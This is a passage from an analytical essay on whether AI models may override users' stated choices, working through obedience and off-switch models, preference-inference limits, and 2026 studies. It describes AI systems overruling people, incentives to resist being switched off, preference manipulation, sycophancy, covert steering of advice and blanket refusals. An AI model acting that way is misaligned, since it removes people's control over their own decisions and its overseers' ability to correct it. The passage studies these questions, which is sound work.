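Another objection is that any role needs a view of what is good for people. A duty to warn someone about falling scaffolding assumes that injury is bad. Defenders can reply that nearly everyone accepts this much, and that the rule doesn't require a ranking of whole lives. This reply works for scaffolding and hazelnuts, but less well for OpenAI's root rule that a model may not engage in a relationship that undermines a user's capacity or desire for human ones. A contented recluse who has thought it over and prefers the chatbot's company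 cannot opt out of this rule. The best defence is that the rule restricts the assistant's conduct and leaves the recluse free to avoid people, much as doctors may not date their patients even when both are willing. That limit is reasonable for a role, but it assumes that human relationships matter even for people who say they don't want them.

Broad wording is also a problem because phrases such as "overstepping" and "genuinely harmful" leave the model to decide how to balance competing aims. Examples such as OpenAI's chainsaw and knife narrow the range of interpretations, as do checklists for particular cases. Doctors also have to interpret broad duties, but a model's misreading affects far more people.

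Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their method amplifies the model's interpretation of its specification. The same model writes the prompts, drafts the checklists and grades the answers. If it took a comment on the diner's weight to be frank advice rather than moralising, it could add that comment to the checklist and reward its own answers for including it. A person who read a sample of the checklists could catch the mistake, but only by applying their own view of where advice ends and moralising begins.

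## Can a system know better than the person's own order?

Under most of the written standards, an assistant that doubts the diner's order should warn her and then follow it. Supporters of preference satisfaction have a reason to object, because an order is only one piece of evidence about what a person prefers. An assistant with months of her lunches on record might be able to tell that today's order is a mistake. If it can, obeying her does not give her what she prefers, and preference satisfaction, which seemed the least paternalistic view, implies that the assistant should overrule her.

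### What obedience costs

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) models this situation. In each round, a person and a robot face several possible actions, which differ in features such as a dish's price and calories. The person puts a fixed weight on each feature, and her reward from an action is the sum of its features, each multiplied by its weight. She knows the weights and the robot does not. She is noisily rational in choosing which action to order. The robot then carries out the order or does something else, with the sole aim of maximising her reward.

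One kind of robot always obeys. Another infers the weights from all her orders so far and takes whichever action scores best on its estimate. Milli and colleagues measure a robot's obedience as the probability that it does what she ordered, and its autonomy advantage as

Δ = E[value of the robot's action − value of the ordered action]

A robot that always obeys has an obedience of 1 and an advantage of 0, so a robot can gain an advantage only by sometimes disobeying.

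The best possible robot picks the action with the highest expected value, averaging over all the weights it considers possible according to their probabilities. Milli and colleagues prove that its advantage is never negative, and that it obeys every order if and only if the person never makes a mistake. As her orders accumulate, its advantage approaches the largest possible, and it eventually follows only the orders that are best for her.

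These results are less surprising than they sound, because the robot receives the order before it acts and can always follow it. If its model is right, it departs from the order only when another action can be expected to turn out better. The theorems make this precise, but they also depend on the model being right.

### The cake order

Suppose the diner prefers either salad or cake, and the dish she prefers is worth 1 to her and the other 0. With β = 1 she orders the dish she prefers 73% of the time, so an order for either dish is e (about 2.7) times as likely if she prefers that dish. The assistant starts with even odds. After seven salads and two cakes, the odds that she prefers salad are e⁷/e² = e⁵, or about 148 to 1. Today's order for cake divides the odds by e, leaving e⁴, or about 55 to 1, which is a probability of 98%. The expected value to her is 0.98 for salad and 0.02 for cake,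 so the assistant sends salad.

If she really prefers salad, an obedient assistant gives her 0.73 a day on average, while one that has learned her taste gives her 1. The possible gain is larger for people who make more mistakes. With β = 0.5, she would order the right dish only 62% of the time, and the gain from ignoring her slips would rise from 0.27 to 0.38. But each order would be weaker evidence of her taste, so the assistant would take longer to learn it. Milli and colleagues found the same trade-off in their simulations.

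With even starting odds, this assistant sends whichever dish the diner has ordered more often. That is a problem if she has just given up dieting and now orders cake every day. She gets salad today and for the next three days, and the odds become even only on the fifth day, when she has ordered each dish seven times.

Asking her to confirm would barely help, because the model treats her answer as one more order with the same chance of error. If she repeats that she wants cake, the probability that she prefers salad falls only to 95%, and she still gets salad. People are probably much less likely to make mistakes when answering a direct question than when tapping on a menu, so a sensible assistant would need a separate error rate for each.

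On the first day, the assistant's choice depends on its prior beliefs. If it starts with odds of 10 to 1 that people prefer salad, a first order for cake lowers the odds to about 3.7 to 1, so the assistant would overrule a new customer. She would have to order cake three times to get it. Milli and colleagues show that a designer can prevent this with a maximum-likelihood estimate, which ignores prior beliefs and picks the weights that make her orders most probable. If the designer caps the weights at some large size, a robot that uses this estimate obeys her first order whenever any weights could make that order the best one. No other robot that infers weights is more obedient to a first order.

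The maximum-likelihood robot also behaves the same way if its designer gets β wrong, but the robot that does best in theory may not. For example, suppose the latter starts with odds of 100 to 1 that the diner prefers cake. After the diner orders seven salads and three cakes, it would send cake if it assumed β = 1, because the orders favor salad by only e⁴, or about 55 to 1. It would send salad if it assumed β = 2, because the orders would then favor salad by e⁸, or nearly 3,000 to 1. The maximum-likelihood robot only compares the number of salads and cakes ordered, so it sends salad in both cases.

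### When the model leaves something out

Suppose today is a colleague's birthday, which makes cake worth 3 to the diner, but the assistant's model doesn't account for birthdays. The assistant still assigns a 98% probability to her preferring salad, so it sends salad, and she loses 2. That 98% assumes that one of two fixed tastes underlies every order she places, so it isn't the probability that salad is right for her today.

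An assistant that allowed for her tastes being different on her birthday would probably obey her. Suppose it is sure of her everyday taste for salad, but thinks there is a one in four chance that a birthday makes cake worth 3 to her, and that cake is otherwise worth 0. Before she orders, it expects cake to be worth 0.75 and salad 1. She would order cake 88% of the time if the birthday mattered to her and 27% of the time if it didn't, so her order raises the chance that it matters to 52%. That raises the expected value of cake to 1.57, and the assistant sends it. The months of salad no longer count against the order, because none of those lunches fell on her birthday.

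Milli and colleagues found a similar pattern in simulations in which a person chose among ten actions that differed in ten features. A robot whose model lacked some of the features was less obedient than it should have been, and sometimes did worse than a robot that always obeyed. A robot whose model included irrelevant features was more obedient than one with the correct model, but it still did better than a robot that always obeyed and eventually gained as much as possible. A designer who is unsure what people care about should therefore include too many features rather than too few.

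A trial period can help detect missing features. A maximum-likelihood robot should be able to explain almost any single order, so if it often can't, its model probably lacks something. Suppose an assistant describes dishes only by price and calories, and soup is exactly halfway between salad and cake on both, so no weights make soup better than both of the others. If the diner keeps ordering soup, she must care about something else, such as having a hot lunch. In the simulations, a robot obeyed the first ten orders while checking how many it could explain one at a time, and kept obeying if the share was too low. It did better than the ordinary robot when features were missing and just as well when none were.

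However, this check would not have detected the birthday. When the only dishes are salad and cake, some taste would explain whichever one the person orders, so the assistant would pass. A ten-day trial is also unlikely to include a birthday. The method works best for considerations that affect many choices, but the most harmful overrides may involve rare ones.

Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but that for now designers should make them err towards obedience. The simulations support erring towards obedience better than they support letting robots decide, because every real model of a person lacks some features.

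### Better by whose preferences

In the theorems, "better" means better by the person's existing weights, which never change. The theorems could justify at most means paternalism, since the robot has no goals for her except her own. They do not support sending salad because it is healthy. If the diner had ordered seven cakes and two salads, the same robot would respond to today's order for salad by sending cake.

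Fixed weights are a strong assumption. *Strategic Attribute Learning* (2024), an economic model of what people choose to find out before a decision, considers a person whose preferences change before they choose. It suggests judging the outcome by the earlier preferences if the person has given in to temptation, but by the later ones if their circumstances have changed, as with illness or parenthood. This seems right, but an order for cake doesn't show which has happened, and an assistant that assumes her tastes are fixed treats every change of mind as a mistake.

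The calculation also leaves out how much the diner dislikes being overruled. Sending salad instead of cake leaves her 0.96 better off on average. If she dislikes having her order changed as much as getting the wrong dish, the override subtracts 1, and obeying is slightly better. A designer could add "matches what she ordered" to the list of features. Leaving it out is an example of the error that made the simulated robots too disobedient, and the feature is easy to miss because nothing on the menu would suggest it.

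### Why behaviour alone cannot separate preferences from errors

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that more data cannot solve these problems, even if the system can already predict everything the person would do in every situation.

A person's behaviour can be explained by a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions and includes all the person's biases. The system observes only the behaviour. Any reward function is compatible with any behaviour, because a planner may ignore the reward and always produce that behaviour.

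The table gives five explanations of the diner's lunches, all of which fit every order she has placed.

| What she wants | How she chooses | What to send today |
|---|---|---|
| Salad | Usually picks the dish she prefers, but sometimes slips | Salad |
| Cake | Usually picks the dish she likes less, but sometimes gets it right by accident | Cake |
| Whatever she orders that day | Never makes a mistake | Cake |
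| The opposite of whatever she orders that day | Always makes a mistake | Salad |
| Nothing in particular | Orders out of habit | Either |

Scientists usually prefer the simplest of several rival explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation, and find that this measure favours the wrong ones. Given a program that predicts the diner's orders, it takes only a few more lines to add that she wants exactly what she orders, or that she wants nothing. The explanation that she wants cake but usually orders the wrong thing is about as long as the explanation that she wants salad and usually orders the right thing, because a programmer can turn one into the other by reversing two signs. Counting the program's running time as well as its length makes no difference.

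A reasonable explanation is probably much longer, because it has to include how strong each bias is and when it operates. In one experiment, people's willingness to pay for goods depended on the last digits of their social security numbers, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. An account of what those people really wanted would have to cover such differences. Armstrong and Mindermann present the claim about length as a conjecture, supported by evidence that judgements of rationality vary between cultures, between individuals, and in the same person from one occasion to the next.

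People still routinely work out what others want, and often agree about it. Armstrong and Mindermann attribute this to shared normative assumptions about what someone is likely to want and what counts as a mistake, which people do not get from observing behaviour. Milli and colleagues make such an assumption when they treat the diner as noisily rational. Almost everyone would accept that people with allergies want to avoid allergic reactions, but the assumption that an unusual order is a slip is much more open to dispute.

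The result weakens one argument for obedience too. Someone who says the assistant should send cake because the diner's order shows what she prefers is assuming that she chooses well. But Groll and Parry argue that obedience can also rest on her right to decide, an argument that does not require inferring her preferences.

One way to get more evidence is to look at how a person reaches a decision. In a poker example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice holds a very strong hand and must decide whether to match Bob's bet. She may want his money, or she may want to flatter him by letting him win. If she works out the odds from the cards, she expects to win, so matching the bet suggests she wants the money. If she judges by Bob's confident manner, she expects to lose, so matching it suggests she wants to flatter him. An observer who could see which calculation she made would know her motive, but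 only if they interpreted her thinking correctly. A lunch assistant might have weaker evidence of this kind, such as whether the diner opened the list of ingredients.

Armstrong and Mindermann also describe what they call the darker side of Milli's argument. A robot that could gain by overruling an irrational person could gain even more by taking control away from them, and might also gain by changing what they do. An assistant that could use advertising to make the diner want soup every day might judge the change worthwhile because the new wish would be easy to satisfy, even if it thought there was only a small chance that the wish reflected her true preferences. Their formal definition of overriding someone's preferences cannot distinguish help from manipulation, because it also counts failing to make a person perfectly rational as an override. They acknowledge that it does not capture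 self-determination.

### Modelling and learning people's errors

If a system needs assumptions about people's errors, its designers can try to write good ones. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) describes a model that infers a person's preferences, false beliefs and susceptibility to temptation together. The paper tests the model on simulated people walking to lunch in a small town with a vegetarian café and two branches of a doughnut shop.

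One of these people, Alice, takes the shortest route to the café, which passes a doughnut shop, and ends up eating doughnuts instead. If she had wanted doughnuts from the start, she would have gone to the shop's other branch, which was nearer. In the model, she prefers the café but discounts hyperbolically, so the doughnuts become too tempting once she is close. Beth, who foresees the temptation, takes a longer route that avoids the shop.

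In another test, the same person went to the doughnut shop twice and took the long route to the café once. The model gave a 59% probability that she preferred the café, while a model that did not account for temptation inferred that she preferred doughnuts. Evans and colleagues also asked 50 people which she preferred, and 54% chose the café. The margin of error was seven points, so this is too close to an even split to show much. At most, it shows that the model's inferences somewhat resemble people's, and people could be wrong about her too.

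A probability of 59% is a much weaker basis for overruling someone than the 98% in the cake example. It is lower partly because the model had data on only three choices, and partly because it considered more explanations. When Evans and colleagues did not say whether Alice knew the town, people more often thought that she didn't know about the nearer branch, or preferred the other one, than that she had given in to temptation. A system that considers only one kind of error will attribute behaviour with other causes to that error, and so will be too confident.

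*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives an example of how badly a wrong assumption can turn out. A student underestimates the work a paper will take. Expecting it to take two weeks, the student starts a month early, but works late into the night and still misses the deadline. A system that attributes this behaviour to short-sightedness might infer that the student enjoys writing at night, and delete the draft so the student can enjoy writing it again.

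They therefore trained a neural network to learn a simulated person's planner from 8,000 examples of behaviour on small maps. Because of Armstrong and Mindermann's result, they had to add assumptions. In both versions, they assumed that the person plans in the same way on similar maps. One version was also given what the person wanted on 7,000 of the maps, and in the other they assumed that the person was close to optimal. The table shows the share of the maximum reward that a system obtained by acting on what it had inferred, averaged over 12 kinds of simulated person.

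| What the system assumed or learned | Share of maximum reward |
|---|---|
| Assumed that the person was optimal | 67% |
| Assumed that the person was noisily rational | 80% |
| Learned the planner, with the person's goals known on most maps | 90% |
| Learned the planner, starting from a nearly optimal one | 86% |
| Learned the planner with no such starting point | 3% |

Learning people's errors helped only with the extra assumptions. The last row shows the outcome without them, which is what one would expect from the impossibility result.

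The neural network was also an imperfect planner. For a person who was optimal, the learned versions obtained about 86% or 87% of the reward, while an exact planner that assumed optimality obtained 98%. Shah and colleagues concluded that this loss outweighed the benefit of learning. But the exact planner obtained only 9% for a person who was merely noisy, so its advantage depended on knowing in advance what kind of planner the person was.

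In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated several biases, including short-sightedness, optimism and loss aversion, to measure how much a wrong assumption about a person's bias matters. Treating a biased person as noisily rational could be worse than relying on prior beliefs alone. In many cases, identifying the kind of bias was enough, even without knowing its exact strength.

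Chan and colleagues also found that mistakes can be informative. In a driving simulation, a far-sighted driver merged into traffic in the same way whatever speed they preferred, so an observer learned almost nothing about that preference. A short-sighted driver who cared enough about speed tried to overtake by going off the road, which revealed the preference. A diner who never gives in to temptation might order salad whether she quite likes cake or can't stand it. One who gives in only when the cake is on display reveals more about how much she likes it. To learn from such mistakes, though, the system needs an accurate model of the person's particular weakness, and the researchers tested only simulated people, whose weaknesses they had chosen themselves.

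### When uncertainty favours leaving the decision to the person

The robot in Milli's model hears an order and then acts. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) lets the robot check with the person first. The robot is considering an action whose value to the person it does not know. It can go ahead, switch itself off, or announce its plan and let the person decide whether to stop it. The paper proves that if the person always decides correctly, letting them decide is never worse than the other two options, and is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad.

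The assistant's action might be replacing the cake with salad. It assigns a 98% chance that the swap is worth 1 to the diner and a 2% chance that it is worth −1, so going ahead is worth 0.96 on average. If the diner never makes mistakes, letting her decide is worth 0.98, because she stops the swap only when it would be bad for her. But if she decides correctly only 73% of the time, letting her decide is worth about 0.71, and the assistant does better by going ahead. When the possible gain and loss are equal, an assistant that favours the swap should let her decide only if she is more likely to be right than it is.

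Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car should not offer the child a large red off switch, because its task is clear and the toddler can't judge whether the car is doing it. Few people would object to this. But under the same calculation, the assistant should ignore an adult's objection to salad if it is confident enough in its judgment.

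*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) extended the analysis to any beliefs the robot might have and any pattern of human error. Whether the robot should let the person decide depends on how likely the action is to be good, how large the gain or loss would be, and how reliably the person decides in each case. If the diner is noisily rational with β = 1, and the loss from a wrong swap is larger than the gain from a right one, the assistant should let her decide once the loss is more than about 15 times the gain. The paper treats the game as one of potential conflict, because a robot that believes a person is too irrational to know what is good for them has an incentive not to let them choose, even though it is trying to benefit them.

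Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, added a step in which the robot learns what the person wants from comparisons, such as which of two risottos tastes better. They prove that if the person sometimes makes mistakes, a robot with no uncertainty about their preferences never leaves the decision to them. In 1,000 simulated runs with 30 comparisons each, a robot that used only its single best estimate never left the decision to the person, while robots that tracked their uncertainty sometimes did. If communication has a cost, a robot with no uncertainty never consults the person, even if the person is perfectly rational.

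This is a good reason for designers to have systems represent their uncertainty, but a system that does so may still overrule someone who makes many mistakes. The reason for deferring also weakens as the system learns, which fits Milli's result that the robot ends up following only the best orders. A diner who wants to keep the final say over her lunch permanently needs an argument that still holds once the assistant knows her well.

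### Evidence that could justify an override

Past choices alone are weak evidence for overriding an order. The 98% in the cake example depended on her having one fixed taste and making random mistakes, and an assistant cannot confirm either assumption from the order log. It needs evidence that today's order in particular is a mistake.

Evidence about what she knows is better. In the hazelnut case, if the assistant has her allergy on file and can see that she never opened the ingredient list, it has good reason to think she didn't know her order contained hazelnuts. This conclusion still needs a normative assumption, but only that she doesn't want an allergic reaction.

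Evidence about how she placed the order can also help. If she normally orders one slice of cake and today orders 11, she has probably pressed the key twice. This kind of slip is close to the random error in Milli's model, and the assistant can correct it without judging whether she should eat cake. But she might be buying for a party, so the assistant should check before changing the number.

Her own instructions can supply an assumption that her behaviour can't, about which of her choices are mistakes. If she has told the assistant to treat any dessert order after a late night as a lapse, she has decided what counts as a mistake. But Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people's views of their own rationality change, sometimes just because questions are asked in a different order. An old instruction is therefore weaker evidence than a recent one, and she should be able to cancel it.

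Regret is harder to interpret. If she has often complained in the afternoon about the cake she had at lunch, the assistant has evidence about her preferences that it could not get from her orders. But Infante and colleagues' reply about Joe applies here too, since she might have regretted the salad if asked at the birthday party.

Finally, an assistant could test its judgement before acting on it. For several months it could record each time it would have overruled the diner, send what she ordered anyway, and ask her afterwards whether the order was a mistake. Suppose it would have overruled her 50 times with an average confidence of 98%, and she agrees that 30 of those orders were mistakes. Its judgement was then right about 60% of the time, so its confidence is no basis for overruling her. This test is a broader version of Milli's trial period, and unlike Milli's it could detect a missing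 birthday if one falls within the trial. It relies on the diner to judge her own mistakes, so a preferentist should find it more convincing than someone who thinks she is wrong about what is good for her.

Even strong evidence of a mistake usually supports telling the diner about it rather than overruling her, as London and Heidari's conditions require. In *When Robots Say No*, Kuzmenko and Shvai (2025) built a simulated test in which a robot given a risky command can comply, refuse, ask for clarification or propose a safer alternative. In one scenario, a supervisor tells a robot to carry a crate that is too heavy for it, and the robot offers to fetch a trolley instead. People rated refusals that came with an alternative as the most trustworthy replies. The assistant could likewise tell the diner about the hazelnuts and offer her a cake without them. If she accepts, it has corrected her mistake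 without needing to know whether she prefers cake or salad.

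## Do choices and ratings track what is good for people?

An assistant might know exactly what the diner prefers and still do her no good. Training on choices and ratings makes sense only if they at least roughly track what is good for people, and replacing them with a system's own judgement requires that judgement to track it better. Several studies from 2026 bear on one of these claims. To measure harm, the researchers first had to decide what counts as good, so each study's findings depend partly on the standard they chose.

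### Agreement that people rate highly

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. If people rate flattering replies highly even when those replies leave them worse off, a system trained on the ratings will learn to do harm.

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first measured how often 11 models side with the people who consult them. On 3,027 general requests for advice, the models endorsed the user's conduct 48% more often than people did. Another 2,000 prompts came from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers vote on who was in the wrong. Readers had voted against every poster, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases. On 6,560 statements about harmful acts, such as copying a former supervisor's signature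 onto a document, the models endorsed the act 47% of the time.

The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being a poster whom the forum had condemned and read a reply that either endorsed or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, participants had an eight-turn conversation with a model about a real conflict from their past. The table shows how average ratings changed when replies endorsed participants' actions instead of disapproving of them.

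| Experiment | Participants | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or neutral tone | 804 | +62% | −28% |
| Imagined conflict, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +43% | −21% |
| Own past conflict, live chat | 800 | +25% | −10% |

In the live chats, these changes were about one point and half a point on seven-point scales. Participants nevertheless rated the endorsing replies 9% to 15% higher in quality. They also trusted the model more and rated themselves about 13% more likely to return to it. Many described it as "objective" or "fair". Labelling the reply as AI-written made people trust it less but did not reduce its effect on their judgement.

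The experiments are good evidence that people give higher ratings to replies that agree with them. They are weaker evidence that agreement caused the harm, because they compared it only with disapproval. The disapproving replies may have caused some of the difference by making people more apologetic. Cheng and colleagues left out a neutral condition partly because people often took "neutral" replies as approval. *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) did compare sycophantic with neutral replies. In one of its studies, with 1,099 people, a single sycophantic conversation did not make participants blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less.

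In the imagined conflicts, the forum's verdict determines who should have apologised. In the live chats, nobody judged who had been in the wrong. A participant who had left a violent partner, for example, might be better off feeling less need to make amends. The live chats therefore show that agreement changes what people intend to do, but not in which cases the change was bad. A model that sides with nearly everyone will still fail the people who are in the wrong, who most need to be told so.

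### High ratings without a change in behaviour

Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, object that Reddit is an unfair comparison because its users expect one another to be argumentative. Cheng and colleagues report that their finding holds when paid online workers provide the human judgements. Maier and colleagues went further by putting human and AI advisers in the same situation.

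Their experiment had 572 participants, some of whom served as advisers. The others decided how they would split a £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity, knowing that the researchers would carry out the winner's decision. Before deciding, they discussed the choice with ChatGPT-5.5 or a human adviser, or had no discussion. The chatbot endorsed the person's plan in 87% of conversations, and the human advisers did so in 47%. So AI was still more sycophantic in a fairer comparison, although people often agreed too.

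Participants rated the chatbot as much more trustworthy than a person and its advice as much better, both by about 0.9 standard deviations. But neither kind of advice significantly changed how much they donated. Average donations were £25.80 after talking to the chatbot, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice.

The experiment could have missed a moderate effect, since the figures are compatible with the chatbot lowering donations by about £10 or raising them by about £1. Only 64% of those who talked to a human adviser believed the adviser was human, which makes the comparison between human and chatbot advisers less clear, though the donation result was the same among those who did believe it. The experiment also had no standard for how much people ought to give, so even a clear fall in donations would not have shown that the advice was bad for anyone. It does show that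 people can rate advice very highly when it makes little or no difference to what they do.

### Choosing to feel understood

People may prefer a flattering assistant even when they can compare it with alternatives. Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people hold short conversations with three unlabelled assistants, in random order. The sycophantic one supported the user's views, the neutral one offered several perspectives, and the challenging one argued back. When participants were asked which they would most like to keep talking to, 54.6% chose the sycophantic assistant. They tended to say that it understood them best and was the easiest to talk to, whereas people who chose the challenging one were more likely to say that it gave the most objective advice. In a separate study of 391 people, participants felt that a sycophantic assistant gave them more emotional support than a neutral one, but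 no more practical help.

These choices are not necessarily mistakes. Someone who has had a terrible day at work may want sympathy from a friend rather than counterarguments. On a hedonist view of well-being, feeling better is a benefit in itself.

The harms may take longer to appear, so the researchers also followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Some talked to one of the three assistants every other day about subjects such as relationships and careers, while a comparison group had no assistant. Participants with the sycophantic assistant felt better after their conversations and found them more helpful than those with the neutral one. But they were less satisfied with their dealings with other people (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), though they did not spend less time with them. They were also nearly as inclined to take a personal problem to the assistant as to close friends and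 family.

A difference of 0.19 points is small, and the researchers had preregistered this measure as exploratory. Their explanation is that people compare how well their friends understand them with how well the assistant seems to. Participants felt better understood by people than by the AI, by 0.56 points with the neutral assistant but only 0.13 with the sycophantic one. The statistics fit this explanation but don't prove it. Lower satisfaction also isn't always a harm, since a person whose friends are poor listeners may have learned something true about them. But for most people, a program that agrees with everything is a bad standard for judging their friends.

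A reward model fitted with the Bradley-Terry formula to first-day choices like these would give the sycophantic assistant the highest score. Nothing in its data would reflect how people felt about their friends three weeks later.

### Approval in real conversations

Experiments can exaggerate a problem by creating the conditions for it. *Who's in Charge?* instead examines 1.5 million conversations that people had with Anthropic's Claude during one week in December 2025. The researchers, some of whom work at Anthropic, consider a conversation disempowering to the extent that it leads the user to hold false beliefs, make value judgements that are not authentically their own, or act in ways that don't fit their values. Transcripts rarely show a person's values, so the researchers mostly had language models rate the potential for such harm.

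Severe risks were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. In some of these, the assistant assured users that relatives or government agencies were conspiring against them. The researchers calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would still have about 76,000 such conversations. Moderate or severe risks appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 5% of those about health, and less than 1% of those about software development.

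In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs up or a thumbs down, users approved of conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment more often than of conversations in general. Approval was also above average when the transcript showed that the user had actually adopted a false belief. It fell well below average only when there were signs, often including regret, that users had acted or judged against their own values. For example, some users sent a partner or relative a message that the assistant had written, and then told the assistant "it wasn't me".

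This suggests that ratings reflect the harms people notice. Asking for ratings a week later would probably catch more regret, but someone who has come to believe in a conspiracy theory would still give a thumbs up.

The evidence on training is more reassuring. The researchers wrote 360 prompts designed to draw out disempowering replies, generated 32 replies to each, and picked the best using one of the scoring models from Claude's training. Selecting harder for a high score had little effect on how common disempowering replies were. The scoring model had been trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, so a developer can apparently avoid amplifying raw approval, although Claude's developer did not train the scoring model to resist it.

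The study covers one company's product and can't follow users after they close the chat. Each thumbs-up or thumbs-down applies to a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a different reply. The study's standard, the user's own values, is less paternalistic than a fixed list of goods but is still open to dispute. For example, someone who asks for a word-for-word break-up message may care more about being kind than about finding the words alone. The researchers also acknowledge that the high ratings could reflect a lasting human wish to defer.

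### Advice that favours the model's own side

If flattering answers get higher ratings, a designer might instead have the system give its honest assessment of what would be best for the user. But on questions without an agreed answer, different models' answers favour different sides, usually without indicating this to the user.

In *Advising or Convincing?*, Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (2026) asked six models 220 contested questions, such as whether governments should cancel student debt and whether a small software team should build on REST or GraphQL. They first made each model pick a side. Then, in fresh conversations, they presented it with a user who leaned one way or the other and wanted help thinking the question through. Two other language models scored each reply from −4 to +4 according to which side it backed.

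Suppose a model picks REST when forced to choose. Its reply scores 3 in favour of REST when the user leans towards REST, and 1 when the user leans towards GraphQL. The average of the two scores, 2, measures how strongly the replies favour the model's own choice. Half their difference, 1, measures how far the replies follow the user. When the researchers simply asked the models to argue for a given side, the second measure averaged 3.87 out of a possible 4 and the first was close to zero, so all six models could set aside their own choice.

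Users who wanted help thinking often did not get it from the models. Replies criticised the user's position one-sidedly 46% of the time when it opposed the model's own choice, and 16% of the time when it matched. Among the critical replies, 85% never mentioned that the model had a view. Claude Sonnet 5 disclosed its view in 42% of its critical replies and Grok 4.6 in 1%. On public policy, three models mostly agreed with the user, Grok argued for its own position, and the other two reached no verdict in about 88% of replies. A person unsure about student debt could get quite different advice depending on which company's model they used.

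A model's internal activity can also reveal its pick when the advice shows no trace of it. Ministral 14B followed users' political leanings almost perfectly, but a simple classifier applied to its internal activity still predicted which side it would pick with 88% accuracy, against a baseline of 53%. Altering that activity reversed the advice in two of the three models whose internals the researchers could access.

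Cholbi's complaint about substituted judgement applies to this steering whether or not it is meant for the user's own good. Secrecy makes the steering worse, because users can't discount a bias they don't know about.

The study involved no human users, so it can't show that the advice changed anyone's mind. It also can't show that the advice was bad, because the researchers chose questions with no correct answer, and a good adviser sometimes criticises a client's position. But if the criticism reflected only the merits of the arguments, it would not depend so heavily on which side each model picked.

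Models don't always advise people to choose what they would choose themselves, so a model's own choice is a poor guide to its advice. When Maier and colleagues had ChatGPT-5.5 make the donation decision by itself, it gave the charity the full £97 in all 20 trials. In conversation, it suggested donating £36.70 on average, close to the human advisers' £35.90.

### Responses to vulnerable users

The case for acting for a person's good is strongest when distress may be affecting their judgement. Lee (2026), in *Adaptive Capitulation*, tested how three models respond to such a person. In a scripted conversation, the user says the day was so hard it felt like dying, and then that people treat them as past their prime at 30. They then ask which luxury item would make them look impressive, since people may find them ridiculous for being the only one without a designer bag. In a second version, they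 ask where to meet someone famous to date, and in a third, they ask how to lose weight and are considering appetite suppressants and cosmetic surgery.

All three models usually told the user that the bag, partner or new body would not solve the underlying problem. They differed in how often they also helped. The table shows how many replies out of 100 supported the user's plan, for instance by recommending a bag.

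| Request | Claude 4.6 | GPT 5.4 | Grok 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A luxury item | 0 | 74 | 98 |
| A famous partner | 0 | 100 | 98 |
| Weight loss, possibly with drugs or surgery | 0 | 100 | 100 |

Claude gave no shopping advice and asked roughly four questions in each reply, such as why the user spent time with people who made them feel ridiculous. GPT said that the user was not ridiculous for lacking a designer bag, then suggested choosing a practical one. Lee considers it a failure when a model sympathises with the user about an unfair world and then helps with the purchase. Lee also considers refusal a failure, because it undermines the user's autonomy and trust. Lee proposes that the model help but include one remark that leaves the user room to see the problem differently, though nobody has yet tested whether this works.

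GPT's reply about the bag mostly follows OpenAI's rules, since it raises a concern and then respects the decision. It would also satisfy London and Heidari, who allow intervention only when there is no time to inform the person. Calling the reply a failure assumes that the wish for a bag is a symptom of distress and should not count as an ordinary preference. That may be true of this user, but many adults buy something expensive after a bad week and are glad they did. The weight-loss request is different, because drugs and surgery carry medical risks that matter on almost any view of well-being.

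Lee's 900 replies are also a smaller sample than they appear, because they came from three scripts, each run 100 times per model at a setting that minimises random variation. The results show that the models respond consistently to these scripts, but provide little evidence about other vulnerable users. No real users took part, so the study could not track which responses helped them later.

Even so, given the same words, one system refused every time and the other two helped nearly every time. At least one of these policies must be wrong for this user, who couldn't tell which from the replies.

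### How much control people accept

People seem reluctant to hand over decisions even to a system that would do better. In *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 243 people played bargaining games in groups of three, trading coloured chips worth different amounts to each player. Every participant played one game with an adviser that suggested trades, one with a coach that commented on the player's own proposals, and one with a delegate that could trade for them. The same language model powered all three and bargained better than people do.

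When players were asked which game they preferred, 44% chose the one with the adviser and 19% the one with the delegate. Yet total group earnings rose significantly only when players had access to the delegate. The model's proposals were better than people's in every game, but players with the adviser or coach often changed or ignored them.

This is weaker evidence than it appears that individuals' preferences fail to track their interests, although the researchers could measure earnings exactly because they fixed what each chip was worth to each player. The evidence that players gained from using the delegate themselves was only suggestive, and some of the benefit went to others, since delegates' offers raised the earnings of players who traded unassisted by 21.6%. A player who turned the delegate down may not have lost much. Earnings also leave out any value people get from making their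 own trades. A diner who enjoys choosing her lunch could reasonably keep doing so even if an assistant would choose slightly better.

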